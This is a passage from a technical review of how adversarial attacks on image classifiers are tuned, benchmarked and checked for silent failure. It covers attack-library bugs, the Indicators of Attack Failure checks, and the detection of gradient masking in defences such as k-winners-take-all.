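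The best configuration for each of the nine CIFAR-10 models used the DLR loss. For six of them, it also used gradient descent and the cosine schedule, which is close to the original FMN with a new loss and tuned numerical settings. For two of the three ImageNet models, the original logit difference loss worked best.

Mura and colleagues attribute the DLR loss's success to its independence from the scale of the logits. This can't be the full explanation, because in $\ell_\infty$ their attack keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, and multiplying the loss by a positive constant doesn't change any signs. But the gap in the DLR's denominator varies with the image, so dividing by it also changes the direction of the gradient, which may be part of why the loss works.

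The best numerical settings varied more than the best configurations did. For gradient descent with the DLR loss and the cosine schedule, the best initial step size ranged from 0.03 to 0.30 across the nine CIFAR-10 models, so a single default could be off by a factor of three or more on some of them. For several of the top configurations, the best step size found was 8/255, the smallest allowed in the search, so a smaller one might have done better.

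Quite different configurations gave similar results once tuned. For every CIFAR-10 model, the three best configurations had median distances within 3% of each other. On one of these models, the three used plain gradient descent, Adam and AdaMax. Results varied more on the ImageNet models, and on one of them the third-best median was 26% above the best. Mura and colleagues list only the top three configurations for each model, so the other nine may have done much worse.

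### One name, several attacks

The same attack can have different default settings in different libraries. In several AttackBench cases, two versions of one attack score as differently as two unrelated attacks would. Scores in the table are percentages, and "original" means the code written by the attack's own authors.

| Attack | Norm and models | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | $\ell_2$, confidence-calibrated | 98.0 (AdvLib, without quantisation) | 82.4 (AdvLib, with quantisation) |
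| APGD | $\ell_1$, CIFAR-10 average | 90.9 (original) | 25.6 (ART) |
| APGD | $\ell_2$, ImageNet average | 95.9 (AdvLib) | 36.2 (original) |
| FMN | $\ell_2$, diffusion-trained | 96.4 (original) | 48.0 (Foolbox) |
| Carlini–Wagner | $\ell_2$, confidence-calibrated | 95.2 (CleverHans) | 44.8 (TorchAttacks) |

The two DDN versions differ in whether they round pixels to whole brightness levels. Rounding moves a pixel value by up to half a level, with a root-mean-square change of about 0.3 levels. Over 3072 values, this adds an $\ell_2$ error of roughly 0.06. A perturbation of size 0.1 would grow to about 0.12, while one of size 1 would hardly change. The benchmark results partly fit this pattern. With rounding, DDN does 4.7 points worse on the undefended model, where small perturbations suffice, and only 0.3 points worse on the diffusion-trained one. Cinà and colleagues don't explain why the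 gap is largest, at 15.6 points, on the confidence-calibrated model.

The larger distance from the rounded version is a valid answer to the narrower question of how small a perturbation can be if someone has to save the image with 256 brightness levels. An evaluator who cares about image files should apply the same rounding to every attack.

Cinà and colleagues attribute the ART library's low score for APGD in $\ell_1$ to restarts. ART makes five by default, while the original code and AdvLib start only once. Restarts are meant to strengthen the attack, but under a query limit they make it look much weaker, because the extra starts use up the queries before AttackBench's search over perturbation budgets reaches small budgets.

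The restarts may not explain the whole gap. On the undefended model, ART's version scores 95.8 in $\ell_2$, only 2 points below the original, but 12 in $\ell_1$. The 90.9 in the table also comes from a variant of APGD developed for $\ell_1$, and Cinà and colleagues don't say whether ART includes the same changes.

The original APGD uses cross-entropy by default, and AdvLib's version uses the DLR loss. On ImageNet, the original scores about 60 points lower in $\ell_2$ and about 58 points lower in $\ell_\infty$. The loss is the most obvious explanation, but Cinà and colleagues didn't run either version with the other's loss. In $\ell_2$ on CIFAR-10, the original does better than AdvLib's version on four of the five models. If the loss is the cause, its effect depends heavily on the models attacked.

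The gap for FMN is harder to explain. Foolbox's version scores 26 to 48 points below the original code on all five CIFAR-10 models in $\ell_2$, yet matches it in $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$. It found an adversarial example for nearly every image, so its low scores come from perturbations that were too large rather than from failed attacks. Cinà and colleagues don't give a cause. Foolbox lists the same FMN defaults for every norm, so a bad default is an unlikely cause unless a value that suits the other norms fails in $\ell_2$. A programming error in the $\ell_2$-specific code could also explain the gap, and the first place to check would be the step that scales the perturbation down to the current radius.

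Five libraries implement Carlini–Wagner, and their versions score 95.2, 88.6, 81.3, 77.0 and 44.8 on the confidence-calibrated model. Some versions take fewer steps within the same budget. ART's, which computes the gradients of two logits separately, made only 478 forward passes per image, compared with about 1,000 for those in CleverHans and AdvLib. But ART's version scores higher than AdvLib's, so the number of steps doesn't explain the ranking.

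### Would the attacks still disagree with equal tuning?

Researchers who propose a new attack usually know how to tune it and have less reason to tune its rivals. This could easily decide a comparison. In the results from Pintor and colleagues on the CIFAR-10 model, DDN is slightly ahead of FMN with dataset-level tuning (0.66 against 0.67), but FMN is ahead with sample-level tuning (0.61 against 0.64). If only one attack had received sample-level tuning, that attack would have won.

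Pintor and colleagues avoided this by tuning all five attacks. Mura and colleagues compared their tuned FMN with a baseline FMN that used an initial step size of 1. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10, Pintor and colleagues had only tried initial step sizes of 10 or more. Part of the reported improvement over the baseline there may therefore come from a poor starting value, which a much simpler search could have corrected. The comparison with APGD is less one-sided because APGD adjusts its own step size and has few settings to tune, though Mura and colleagues also switched off its restarts.

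Running every attack at its defaults treats them alike in one sense and shows what users get if they change nothing, but it puts attacks that need tuning at a disadvantage. ALMA may be one of these, because it sets its step size from a rough estimate of the final distance, and one default estimate is unlikely to suit five models that differ greatly in robustness. This could explain why its scores vary so much from model to model, but Cinà and colleagues ran it only at its defaults, so their results can't test this explanation.

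Equal tuning is also hard to define. Attacks given the same number of runs can use different amounts of computation, since each step of FAB computes a gradient for every class. The results also depend on the range of values chosen for each setting. Carlini–Wagner was at a disadvantage even in the comparison by Pintor and colleagues, who planned nine descents of up to 250 steps for each run but reported the distances after 1,000 forward passes. Unless some descents stopped early, the attack had completed only four of the nine by then.

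With these reservations, the results suggest that tuning removes much of the disagreement on robust CIFAR-10 models. On the three such models that Pintor and colleagues tested, the largest of the five median $\ell_2$ distances exceeded the smallest by 30%, 50% and 21% with dataset-level tuning, and by 10%, 7% and 3% with sample-level tuning. The similar medians of the top configurations in HO-FMN also suggest this, although those configurations all belong to one attack.

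Large differences remained on MNIST. On the MNIST model in the table, Carlini–Wagner's median was more than three times FMN's under both kinds of tuning. Carlini–Wagner's unfinished weight search may partly explain this gap. Results also differed on another MNIST model, trained for provable robustness, where the sample-level medians were 0.79 for DDN, 0.94 for FMN, 1.61 for Brendel–Bethge and 2.97 for FAB. Pintor and colleagues suspect that noisy gradients and flat regions around the clean images hinder FMN on such models. More tuning of the same kind may not help an attack whose gradients are uninformative at the start.

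Even where the medians agree, the attacks may differ on individual images. Neither Pintor and colleagues nor Mura and colleagues publish distances for each image, so we can't tell from their results how much the per-sample minimum of several well-tuned attacks would improve on the best single attack.

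## How does an attack fail without reporting an error?

Even with good settings, an attack can fail because its code discards the best perturbation it finds or because the model's gradients don't give it a useful direction, and the program may still finish normally. A fixed-budget attack that fails this way makes the image look robust. A minimum-norm attack usually still returns a misclassified image, but at a larger distance than necessary. That distance is a valid upper bound on the true minimum, so nothing in the output looks wrong.

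Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, propose the first automatic checks for such silent failures. They describe six ways a gradient-based attack can fail, and give an indicator to detect each failure and a remedy to fix it. They designed the checks for attacks such as PGD, which lower a loss $L$ step by step within a fixed budget.

### Failures that come from the model

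An attack may have no gradient to follow, either because part of the model has no derivative, as with JPEG compression, or because the numbers involved round to zero. The indicator triggers if the gradient at the unmodified image has length zero or if computing it causes an error. The remedy, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), runs the model as usual on the forward pass but treats the troublesome part's output as equal to its input on the backward pass. JPEG compression changes an image only slightly, so the resulting gradient is inexact but still useful.

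In other models the gradient exists but is misleading, because the loss jumps up and down between neighbouring images or changes at random from one pass to the next. To detect this, Pintor and colleagues draw $s = 100$ random points within an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.001 of the image and compute the average relative change in the loss, capped at 1:

$$V(x) = \min\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left|\frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0}\right|,\ 1\right).$$

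Here $L_0$ is the loss at the image and $L_i$ is the loss at the $i$-th random point. The indicator triggers if $V$ is at least 10%. For example, if the loss is 2.0 at the image and the losses at the random points differ from it by 0.3 on average, $V$ is 15%. The remedy, expectation over transformation (EoT), averages the loss over many random perturbations, or over the model's own random transformations, so that the attack follows the general slope instead of the noise.

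The exact threshold hardly matters for the nine models they tested. The average $V$ was 0.41 for k-winners-take-all and 1.00 for a defence that transforms its input at random, but only about 0.03 or less for the other seven. (The paper's pseudo-code draws the points from a cube with sides of 0.001 instead of a ball. On a CIFAR-10 image those points are typically 16 times as far away, so the two versions could give different values of $V$.)

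### Failures in the search

Some attacks find an adversarial example but return a point that is not adversarial. PGD, for example, can cross the decision boundary and then step back over it before the run ends. If the code returns the last point, it reports a failure. The indicator triggers when the last point is not adversarial but an earlier one was, and the remedy is to return the best point of the whole run. Pintor and colleagues found this fault in the PGD code of four widely used libraries (CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and TorchAttacks 3.2.6). They suggest that anyone who evaluated a defence with these versions repeat the evaluation once the code is fixed.

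An attack may also stop while it is still making progress. To detect this, they record the lowest loss found up to each step, $\hat L^{(i)}$, and measure how much of its total fall came in the last $k = 10$ of $n$ steps:

$$D(x) = \frac{\hat L^{(n-k)} - \hat L^{(n)}}{\max_i \hat L^{(i)} - \min_i \hat L^{(i)}}.$$

The indicator triggers if $D$ is 1% or more. Suppose the lowest loss falls from 5 to −3 over the run and was −2.8 with ten steps left. The last ten steps then account for 0.2 of the total drop of 8, so $D = 0.2/8 = 2.5\%$, and the attack needs more steps or larger ones.

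The next failure occurs in attacks on a surrogate, a substitute model that is easier to differentiate than the real target. The indicator triggers when a perturbation fools the surrogate but not the target. The evaluator then needs a surrogate or a loss that accounts for every part of the defence, which usually means designing an attack for that defence.

Finally, an attack can get stuck in a flat region or a poor local minimum. To test for this, Pintor and colleagues remove the limit on the perturbation's size. The allowed region then includes images of every class, so adversarial examples certainly exist. If the attack still finds none, its search has failed. The remedy is a different loss that steers the attack away from such regions, but there is no general rule for choosing one.

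The order of the checks saves computation. The two tests of the model come first, on ten random images, to avoid running a full attack on useless gradients. After the attack, the evaluator checks for discarded successes, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure, and repeats the attack on the affected images. If the attack still fails without triggering any of these checks, the evaluator runs the test without a size limit, again on ten images. In the tests on ten images, one positive result is enough to report a failure.

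### What the checks found in published defences

Pintor and colleagues re-evaluated seven defences on 100 test images each. The table gives the robust accuracy in percent under the original attack, APGD with two losses, and the repaired attack.

| Defence | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| k-winners-take-all | 67 | 35 | 28 | 9 |
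| Random input transformations | 32 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Ensemble diversity | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neighbourhood detector | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 |
| JPEG compression | 74 | 51 | 70 | 1 |
| Deep neural rejection | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 |

The distilled network is so confident that its softmax output saturates and the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. Computing the loss from the logits instead reduced its robust accuracy from 95% to 1%. The ensemble-diversity defence combines several networks trained to differ from each other, and its original evaluation used only ten steps of PGD. With 100 steps, its robust accuracy fell from 48% to 0%. A ten-step run that makes any progress will always trigger the convergence indicator, because the indicator checks the last ten steps, which are the whole run.

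The attack on the k-winners-take-all model failed for several reasons: the model's loss was noisy, PGD discarded successes on 23% of the images, and some runs had not converged. The repaired attack averages the loss over 2,000 random points. Each point needs one forward and one backward pass, so a single step takes 4,000 queries, twice what AttackBench allows for an entire attack. Two of the indicators still triggered after the repair, so the true robust accuracy may be below 9%.

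The neighbourhood detector rejects images around which the model's output changes in a suspicious way, and deep neural rejection adds an extra class for suspicious inputs. The original attacks on both used the raw gradient, which was too small to make progress. APGD normalises its steps, so its cross-entropy version did well. The DLR version did much worse on deep neural rejection because the model gives nearly equal scores to unusual inputs, which makes the denominator of that loss extremely small. On distillation, only the DLR version worked. Changing the loss can therefore decide whether an attack breaks a defence, and neither loss is more reliable on all seven defences.

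Pintor and colleagues chose most of these defences because earlier work had already exposed errors in their evaluations, so the sample can't show how often published evaluations go wrong. To check for false alarms, they ran 100-step PGD on an undefended network and an adversarially trained one. No indicator triggered, and the robust accuracies were 0% and 48%.

The results on six more recent robust models are harder to interpret. With no limit on the perturbation size, APGD failed on between two and ten of the ten images tested, depending on the model and the loss. Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable, but they did not repair the attacks, so we don't know how much repairs would have lowered the robust accuracies. An attack can fail when it moves far from the image but still search well within 8/255.

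One of the six is the confidence-calibrated defence, where APGD failed on all ten images. Cinà and colleagues tested the same defence in AttackBench, where the original APGD code found an adversarial example for every image. The two groups may have treated the model differently or used different step sizes, but neither paper explains the discrepancy. The test's result evidently depends on how one runs the attack without a limit.

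Pintor and colleagues warn that an evaluation may be unsound even if it triggers no indicator. They compare their method to software testing, which finds known kinds of bugs but can't prove that a program has none. A stronger attack may still lower the robust accuracy.

### Which checks carry over to minimum-norm attacks

The experiments in *Indicators of Attack Failure* involve almost only fixed-budget attacks, so the adaptations below are inferences from how minimum-norm attacks work.

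The two tests of the model need no change, since they run before any attack. But they examine the loss only around the unmodified image. An attack that starts its search elsewhere, such as Brendel–Bethge, may find useful gradients near the boundary even if there are none around that image.

For minimum-norm attacks, the check for discarded successes needs to be stricter and compare the returned distance with the smallest distance of any misclassified image in the run. Suppose an attack passes through a misclassified image at distance 0.32 but returns one at 0.41. The original indicator does not flag this because the returned image is adversarial, yet the reported distance is 28% larger than the smallest one found.

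The convergence check should also use distances. Near the end of a successful run of an attack like DDN or FMN, the loss hovers around its value at the decision boundary while the distance keeps shrinking. If the smallest distance so far was 0.50 ten steps before the end and is 0.48 at the end, it fell by 4%, and more steps would probably help. It is better to divide this late improvement by the final distance than by the total fall in distance. Brendel–Bethge might start at distance 10 and end at 0.50, so a late improvement of 0.05 would be only about 0.5% of the total fall but 10% of the final distance.

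If the step size shrinks on a schedule, as FMN's does, the curve can flatten before the attack converges. Running the attack again with twice as many steps is a more reliable test of convergence.

Transfer failure is a greater risk for minimum-norm attacks because their results lie just across the surrogate's boundary. If the target's boundary is slightly farther away, the perturbation fails. For example, the original evaluation of the JPEG defence in the table ran DeepFool, a minimum-norm attack, on the model without the compression step, then tried the results on the full defence. 78% of the images showed transfer failure. The repaired attack used BPDA to include the compression and aimed for a confident misclassification.

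Maximising confidence conflicts with finding the smallest perturbation. Including the compression in the model under attack makes more sense for a minimum-norm attack, because the search then looks for the right boundary. If only a surrogate is available, one can scale up the perturbation found on it until it fools the target, as Schott and colleagues did with their transfer attacks.

Most minimum-norm attacks already run without a size limit, so the test without one needs no extra run. The attack fails the test on any image for which it returns nothing. But an attack can pass on every image and still be useless. In $\ell_\infty$ on the k-winners-take-all model, AdvLib's version of FAB found an adversarial example for 99.9% of the images, yet Cinà and colleagues give it an optimality score of 0.6 out of 100. AdvLib's $\ell_\infty$ version of Carlini–Wagner succeeded on every image of the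 confidence-calibrated model and also scored 0.6. Scores this low mean that most of the distances were close to, or above, the largest per-sample minimum in the test set.

### Bugs in the attack libraries

Cinà and colleagues also found several coding errors while running AttackBench:

- The original Brendel–Bethge code crashes if its initialisation doesn't produce the misclassified starting images it needs.
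- The DeepFool code in TorchAttacks crashes with an index error if an image in a batch has a label equal to the number of classes.
- Foolbox's FMN can crash in $\ell_0$ during the projection step, also because of an index outside the valid range.
- The FAB code in TorchAttacks has no case for $\ell_1$ and crashes there.

A crash goes unreported if the evaluation script catches the error and continues. Libraries usually attack many images at once (128 at a time for CIFAR-10 in AttackBench), so one bad image can spoil the results for a whole batch.

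Something like this may explain the poor results of Brendel–Bethge in AttackBench. In $\ell_\infty$ on the undefended model, Foolbox's version succeeded on only 7.7% of the images and scored 3.9. It averaged 751 forward passes but only 17 backward passes, so it hardly began its walk along the boundary. On the confidence-calibrated model, the same code made 634 backward passes, succeeded on 92% of the images and scored 90.7. The walk seems to work well, and the problem is probably finding a starting image. The algorithm is therefore better than its average score of 32 suggests.

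AttackBench's model wrapper, described earlier, keeps successes from being discarded, and Pintor and colleagues recommend a similar one. But a wrapper can only save what the search finds, so it doesn't help with bad gradients, slow convergence or failed starts.

Because of the wrapper, an attack's benchmark score can also be better than the result users get. Someone who calls a library directly gets the point the library returns, which may be worse than the one AttackBench saved and scored. To match the benchmark's distances, users need their own wrapper.

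The wrapper's query limit can also make an attack appear to have converged when it has not. Beyond the limit, the wrapper returns zero gradients, so the attack stops improving. The convergence check should cover only the steps before the limit.

### A high score without a search

The version of APGD mentioned earlier, which scored 66.2 without searching, comes from TorchAttacks. On all five CIFAR-10 models, it made one forward pass per image and no backward passes, so it should score zero on each. The next table shows its $\ell_\infty$ results in percent, alongside those of ART's version of Brendel–Bethge.

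| Model | APGD (TorchAttacks): success rate | Score | Brendel–Bethge (ART): success rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 5.2 | 66.0 | 10.3 | 0.5 |
| Certified | 61.0 | 59.2 | 61.0 | 59.2 |
| Confidence-calibrated | 10.1 | 61.7 | 13.7 | 0.7 |
| k-winners-take-all | 34.5 | 56.4 | 34.5 | 56.4 |
| Diffusion-trained | 7.6 | 63.2 | 7.6 | 63.2 |

On three models, Brendel–Bethge also made no backward passes, and its results were identical to APGD's. On the other two, it made a few backward passes and found some additional adversarial examples, but its score was close to zero. An attack thus scores far higher when it finds no additional examples than when it finds a few, which suggests that the benchmark computes the score incorrectly when every distance is either zero or infinite.

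Cinà and colleagues don't explain these scores. One possibility is that the scoring code has only a single point of the robustness curve to work with, the clean accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0$, and draws a straight line from there to zero at $\varepsilon_0$. The area under the line would be half the box, and the score would be

$$s = \frac{0.5}{1 - A_\star / (\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0)},$$

which is always at least 0.5. All five of APGD's scores fit this, but so might other explanations. Recording failures at distance zero is not one of them, since that would give scores above 100%. Running the public scoring code on a list of zeros and infinities would settle the question.

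The fault that stopped APGD so early seems to appear only when the attack processes images in batches. When Cinà and colleagues attacked one image at a time, the TorchAttacks version scored 98.5, about the same as the original code. The failed run made only one forward pass, too few to try the ten budgets that AttackBench normally uses, so it probably ended during the first trial.

The anomaly doesn't affect the attack frontier, because the run contributed only the zero distances that every attack gets for misclassified images. It is also easy to detect. An attack did not search if its success rate equals the model's error rate on unmodified images, or if it is gradient-based and made no backward passes.

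### Fixes and newer tools

Cinà and colleagues don't say whether the libraries have fixed these bugs, and neither do Trebiani and colleagues in the documentation of the newer AttackBenchLib. AttackBenchLib lists Foolbox's FMN and the TorchAttacks versions of DeepFool and APGD as implemented, but this only means the benchmark can call them. It lists DeepRobust's DeepFool as not yet functional.

Users can test their installed version on a problem with a known answer. On the two-pixel linear classifier from the first section, an $\ell_2$ attack should return a distance close to 0.30. Running the same images one at a time and then in a batch would expose a fault like the one in TorchAttacks, though random starting points can also cause small differences between the two runs.

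Some evaluation tools now include automatic checks. AutoAttack, the ensemble that Croce and Hein built around APGD, prints a warning if the model behaves randomly or its gradients are zero. Pintor and colleagues say their work inspired these warnings. *Auto-ART* (2026) goes further, combining a review of nine sources with testing software that has a module for each of five gaps the review identified. The review also shows that old failures recur in new defences. For example, evaluators overestimated the robustness of diffusion-based purification, which uses an image generator to clean the input before classification, because they relied on a single random purification and on faulty gradients.

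*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of the paths PGD takes during an attack, likewise describes robustness evaluations as particularly sensitive to how an attack is configured and implemented. Detecting a failure is easier to automate than repairing it. A program can save the best point or add steps, but Pintor and colleagues found no automatic way to choose a better loss or adapt an attack to a new defence.

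## How can one tell that gradient masking has inflated the distances?

On the k-winners-take-all model in AttackBench, FAB finds an adversarial example for 98.2% of the images but scores only 1.2 out of 100 in $\ell_2$. The same code scores 96.9 on the undefended model. Gradient masking is very likely the cause, because the model's designers intended it to mask gradients. Most models' designers don't state such an aim, so an evaluator has to infer masking from how the attacks behave.

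### A defence that breaks the gradient on purpose

*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) replaces the ReLU with a function that keeps the $k$ largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. The number $k$ is a fixed share of the layer's outputs, such as a tenth.

Suppose a layer outputs 3.00, 2.01 and 2.00, and $k = 2$, so it keeps only the first two. If a tiny change to the image raises the third output to 2.02, the layer keeps the third instead of the second. If the next layer multiplies the second output by 5 and the third by −5, their combined contribution jumps from 10.05 to −10.10. With a ReLU, which keeps all three, it would move only from 0.05 to −0.05.

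When a switch changes which of a layer's outputs survive, the next layer receives a different input, which can set off more switches there. Xiao and colleagues prove that, for a single layer with random weights, a smaller change to the input is enough to cause a switch when the layer is wider. Between switches the network is linear, so its gradient is correct, but only within a tiny region. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) plots the correct class's lead along a random direction. The lead alternates between roughly constant stretches and jumps, although the largest perturbation plotted changes the input by only 0.1%.

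The table gives Cinà and colleagues' scores for seven $\ell_2$ attacks on this model and on two models with ordinary activations. Each row uses the same implementation on all three models.

| Attack | k-winners-take-all: success rate | k-winners-take-all: score | Undefended: score | Diffusion-trained: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool (Foolbox) | 100 | 0.9 | 67.2 | 50.0 |
| FAB (AdvLib) | 98.2 | 1.2 | 96.9 | 95.6 |
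| ALMA (AdvLib) | 100 | 37.6 | 98.9 | 98.4 |
| Carlini–Wagner (AdvLib) | 94.8 | 79.0 | 96.0 | 94.4 |
| DDN (Foolbox) | 100 | 83.2 | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| FMN (original) | 100 | 83.7 | 97.6 | 96.4 |
| APGD (AdvLib) | 100 | 95.8 | 96.8 | 95.7 |

Cinà and colleagues don't analyse this pattern, but the algorithms may explain it. FAB and DeepFool use the local gradient to estimate both the direction of the boundary and its distance. Suppose the correct class leads by 2, and within the current region the lead falls by 0.1 per unit of distance. Both attacks then place the boundary at a distance of 20. The lead might drop below zero at a distance of 0.3, where a few outputs switch, but the gradient carries no information about such jumps. FAB moves to the distant point, comes back a little, and repeats the estimate with another local gradient.

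DDN takes only the direction from the gradient. Its radius depends on whether the model misclassifies the current point, so a misleading gradient wastes a step but doesn't send the attack far away. Attacks also find errors by chance on such a jagged surface. When Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD on a k-winners-take-all model, the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to find its adversarial examples by chance. Each such success lets DDN shrink its radius. FMN uses a distance estimate like FAB's, but only until its first success. ALMA fits this explanation less well because it sets its step size from the first gradient, which on this model may be quite unlike the later ones.

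One could test this interpretation by running FAB with gradients averaged over many nearby points. If its distances then fell to DDN's level, the local gradient estimate had inflated them. However, FAB used only about 740 queries per image on this model, compared with 1,980 on the undefended one, so many of its runs must have ended early. That could also explain the larger distances.

### A wide spread between different kinds of attack

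The first thing to look for is a wide spread between the attacks' results on the same model, which the evaluator can check without running more attacks once the pool has been run. Apart from DeepFool, which is weak everywhere, the attacks in the table are within 4 points of each other on the diffusion-trained model, but they are almost 95 points apart on the k-winners-take-all model.

The spread shows that some attacks return distances far above what is achievable on this model, but not why. A bug or a bad default would have the same effect, so the evaluator also needs results from the same code on a comparable undefended model. FAB's 96.9 on the undefended model makes a plain bug unlikely, but masking is still only one possible cause. For example, ALMA trails DDN by 35 points on the confidence-calibrated model, perhaps only because of an unsuitable step size.

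FAB's distances alone are not a reliable test for gradient masking, because FAB sometimes works better than other attacks on a defence that masks gradients. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) reports that, on a defence that restricts the network's hidden features, robust accuracy was 32.32% under PGD, 8.16% under APGD and 0.71% under FAB. Different defences distort gradients in different ways, so an attack that fails on one may be the best choice on another.

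The spread in the pool's results is also informative only if the attacks differ enough from one another, because two nearly identical attacks will agree on almost any model. Carlini and colleagues warn against running many such attacks, giving the example of PGD and the Basic Iterative Method, which differ in little more than PGD's random start.

### Attacks that do better than they should

A gradient contains information that an attacker without access to the model lacks. An attack that uses it should therefore win, and Athalye and colleagues build most of their warning signs on this expectation. They list five:

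- One large gradient step does better than many small ones.
- A black-box attack, which sees only the model's outputs, does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no size limit fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples within a budget where gradient attacks found none.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

The last sign, accuracy that rises with the budget, can't appear in a curve drawn from minimum-norm distances, because sorting the distances produces a curve that never rises, however inaccurate they are. It can appear when a fixed-budget attack runs separately at each budget. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes such behaviour for APGD on a classifier trained on voting data. On two other classifiers in that study, the gradient was exactly zero, which the study attributes to the limits of floating-point arithmetic in models that had become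 completely confident. A modified DLR loss avoided the problem.

For minimum-norm attacks, an especially useful sign of gradient masking is that a black-box attack finds smaller distances than gradient-based attacks do. The decision-based Boundary Attack, for example, starts from a misclassified image and takes random steps along the boundary, keeping those that bring it closer to the original. According to Carlini and colleagues, its distances are often comparable to those of the best white-box attacks, but black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries per image.

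They recommend comparing the attacks image by image, because an average can hide the images on which the gradient fails. There should be very few images on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds, and any such images are worth checking for something in common. A narrow win for the gradient-free attack on a few images doesn't prove masking, since the decision-based HopSkipJump also beat a PGD loop on some images when attacking ordinary networks, in the small comparison of two attacks per norm described earlier.

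RobustBench automates a version of this check. Its standard test, AutoAttack, runs three gradient-based attacks and then Square, a black-box attack that alters random square patches and keeps the alterations that help. If Square succeeds on images where the other three failed, the test flags the evaluation as possibly unreliable. The flag applies to only one perturbation budget. Square can also fail if a model rounds its scores coarsely, because it relies on changes in those scores to tell which alterations help.

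If random noise, the crudest black-box attack, matches a gradient attack on a real network, something is badly wrong with the gradient attack. For a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 images, with $d = 3072$ and no box constraint, a random perturbation of $\ell_2$ size $r$ typically changes the score by about $r\|w\|_2/\sqrt{d}$, or 1/55 of the change in the best direction. The best of 100,000 samples does about 4.3 times better than a typical one, so random search should need a perturbation about $55/4.3 \approx 13$ times the minimal size. Its failure to match a gradient attack therefore reveals almost nothing about whether the gradient attack works.

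Carlini and colleagues suggest sampling a few hundred thousand perturbations for each of about a hundred images. The search starts with large perturbations, and each success restricts it to smaller ones.

White-box attacks that don't use gradient descent can also reveal inflated distances. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) describes one for ReLU networks that has no step size to tune. It reached robust accuracies similar to, or significantly lower than, those of PGD and Carlini–Wagner. Where they were lower, the standard attacks had overestimated robustness, but not necessarily because of masking, since gradient descent can also stop at a poor local optimum when the gradients are sound.

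Gradient-free attacks usually do worse than gradient-based ones, which is only weak evidence against masking because they may have run out of queries. Carlini and colleagues also note that existing gradient-free attacks do poorly on randomized models, which are a common source of useless gradients.

### Perturbations from another model

Transfer attacks, such as those in Schott and colleagues' pool, offer another check. If a perturbation computed on a substitute model with good gradients fools the defended model and is smaller than the one the white-box attack found, the white-box attack missed a perturbation it should have found using the defended model's own gradients.

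The choice of substitute model matters a great deal. Carlini and colleagues advise using one as close to the target as possible, ideally the same network without the defence. They also suggest using an adversarially trained model or attacking several models at once, and choosing perturbed inputs that the substitute misclassifies with high confidence.

Xiao and colleagues tested their defence with perturbations from an independently trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagree. Two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly internally if training starts from different random weights, and even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. An attack that succeeds less than half the time can't refute a claimed robust accuracy of 50% or less. Xiao and colleagues claimed 13.1% for a k-winners-take-all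 network with ordinary training and 50.0% for one with adversarial training, so their transfer test was unlikely to contradict either figure.

Tramèr and colleagues then attacked both networks with gradients averaged over 20,000 random points around the current image, and the robust accuracies fell to 0% and 0.16%. Adversarial training without the new activation gives much higher robust accuracy, so the defence had made the network less robust.

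Researchers still use weak transfer as evidence against gradient masking. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, found that transferred perturbations had almost no effect while white-box attacks had a strong one, and treats this as inconsistent with masking. The study has other evidence that the gradients are informative, including attacks that grow stronger with more steps. The transfer result adds little to that evidence, because transferred perturbations would also have almost no effect if the substitute model were poor.

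### Distances that keep falling

Doubling the number of steps, the convergence test from the previous section, can also hint at masking, as can adding restarts. If the distances shrink, the earlier ones were too large, but masking is only one possible cause. On a loss surface like that of k-winners-take-all, where attacks succeed largely by luck, every extra step is another chance to succeed, so the distances may keep shrinking slowly for a very long time. Ordinary slow convergence and too small a step size look much the same. Carlini and colleagues mention a case in which white-box gradient descent needed a million iterations.

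Distances that stay the same when an attack runs for more steps do not rule out gradient masking. An attack that receives a zero gradient never moves, so its result is the same after 100 steps as after 10,000. *MemLoss* (2025), which proposes a form of adversarial training, reports that more steps and restarts barely lowered its model's robust accuracy, and takes this as a sign that the evaluation is free of masking. That may well be right, and the paper also used AutoAttack, but the stability alone is equally consistent with a stuck attack.

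A less familiar sign of gradient masking is that attacks optimising the wrong norm do almost as well as those optimising the right one. Tramèr and colleagues noticed this in the original k-winners-take-all results. Xiao and colleagues had measured robustness in $\ell_\infty$, but two of their attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, minimised the $\ell_2$ norm. These two should have done clearly worse than the $\ell_\infty$ attacks, but the robust accuracies were often within a few percentage points of each other, which suggests that the $\ell_\infty$ attacks weren't working. An evaluator can make the same comparison with distances by measuring the $\ell_2$ attacks' perturbations in $\ell_\infty$ and checking how close they come to those from the $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

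### Testing the gradient itself

One can also check the gradient without comparing attacks. *DRIFT* (2025) moves the image a short distance in ten random directions and compares the actual change in the loss with the change the gradient predicts. For that paper's defence on ImageNet, the mismatch was below 0.042 in 95% of measurements, and the gradients were neither tiny nor huge.

A large mismatch in this test means that the gradient is wrong, but a small one means only that it is right close to the input. The longest move had an $\ell_2$ length of 0.01. Spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values of a standard ImageNet input, that changes each value by about 0.00003, while a common $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 allows about 600 times as much. A k-winners-take-all network could pass whenever the moves were too short to switch any outputs on or off. Testing whether the gradient helps an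 attack requires moves as long as the attack's own steps.

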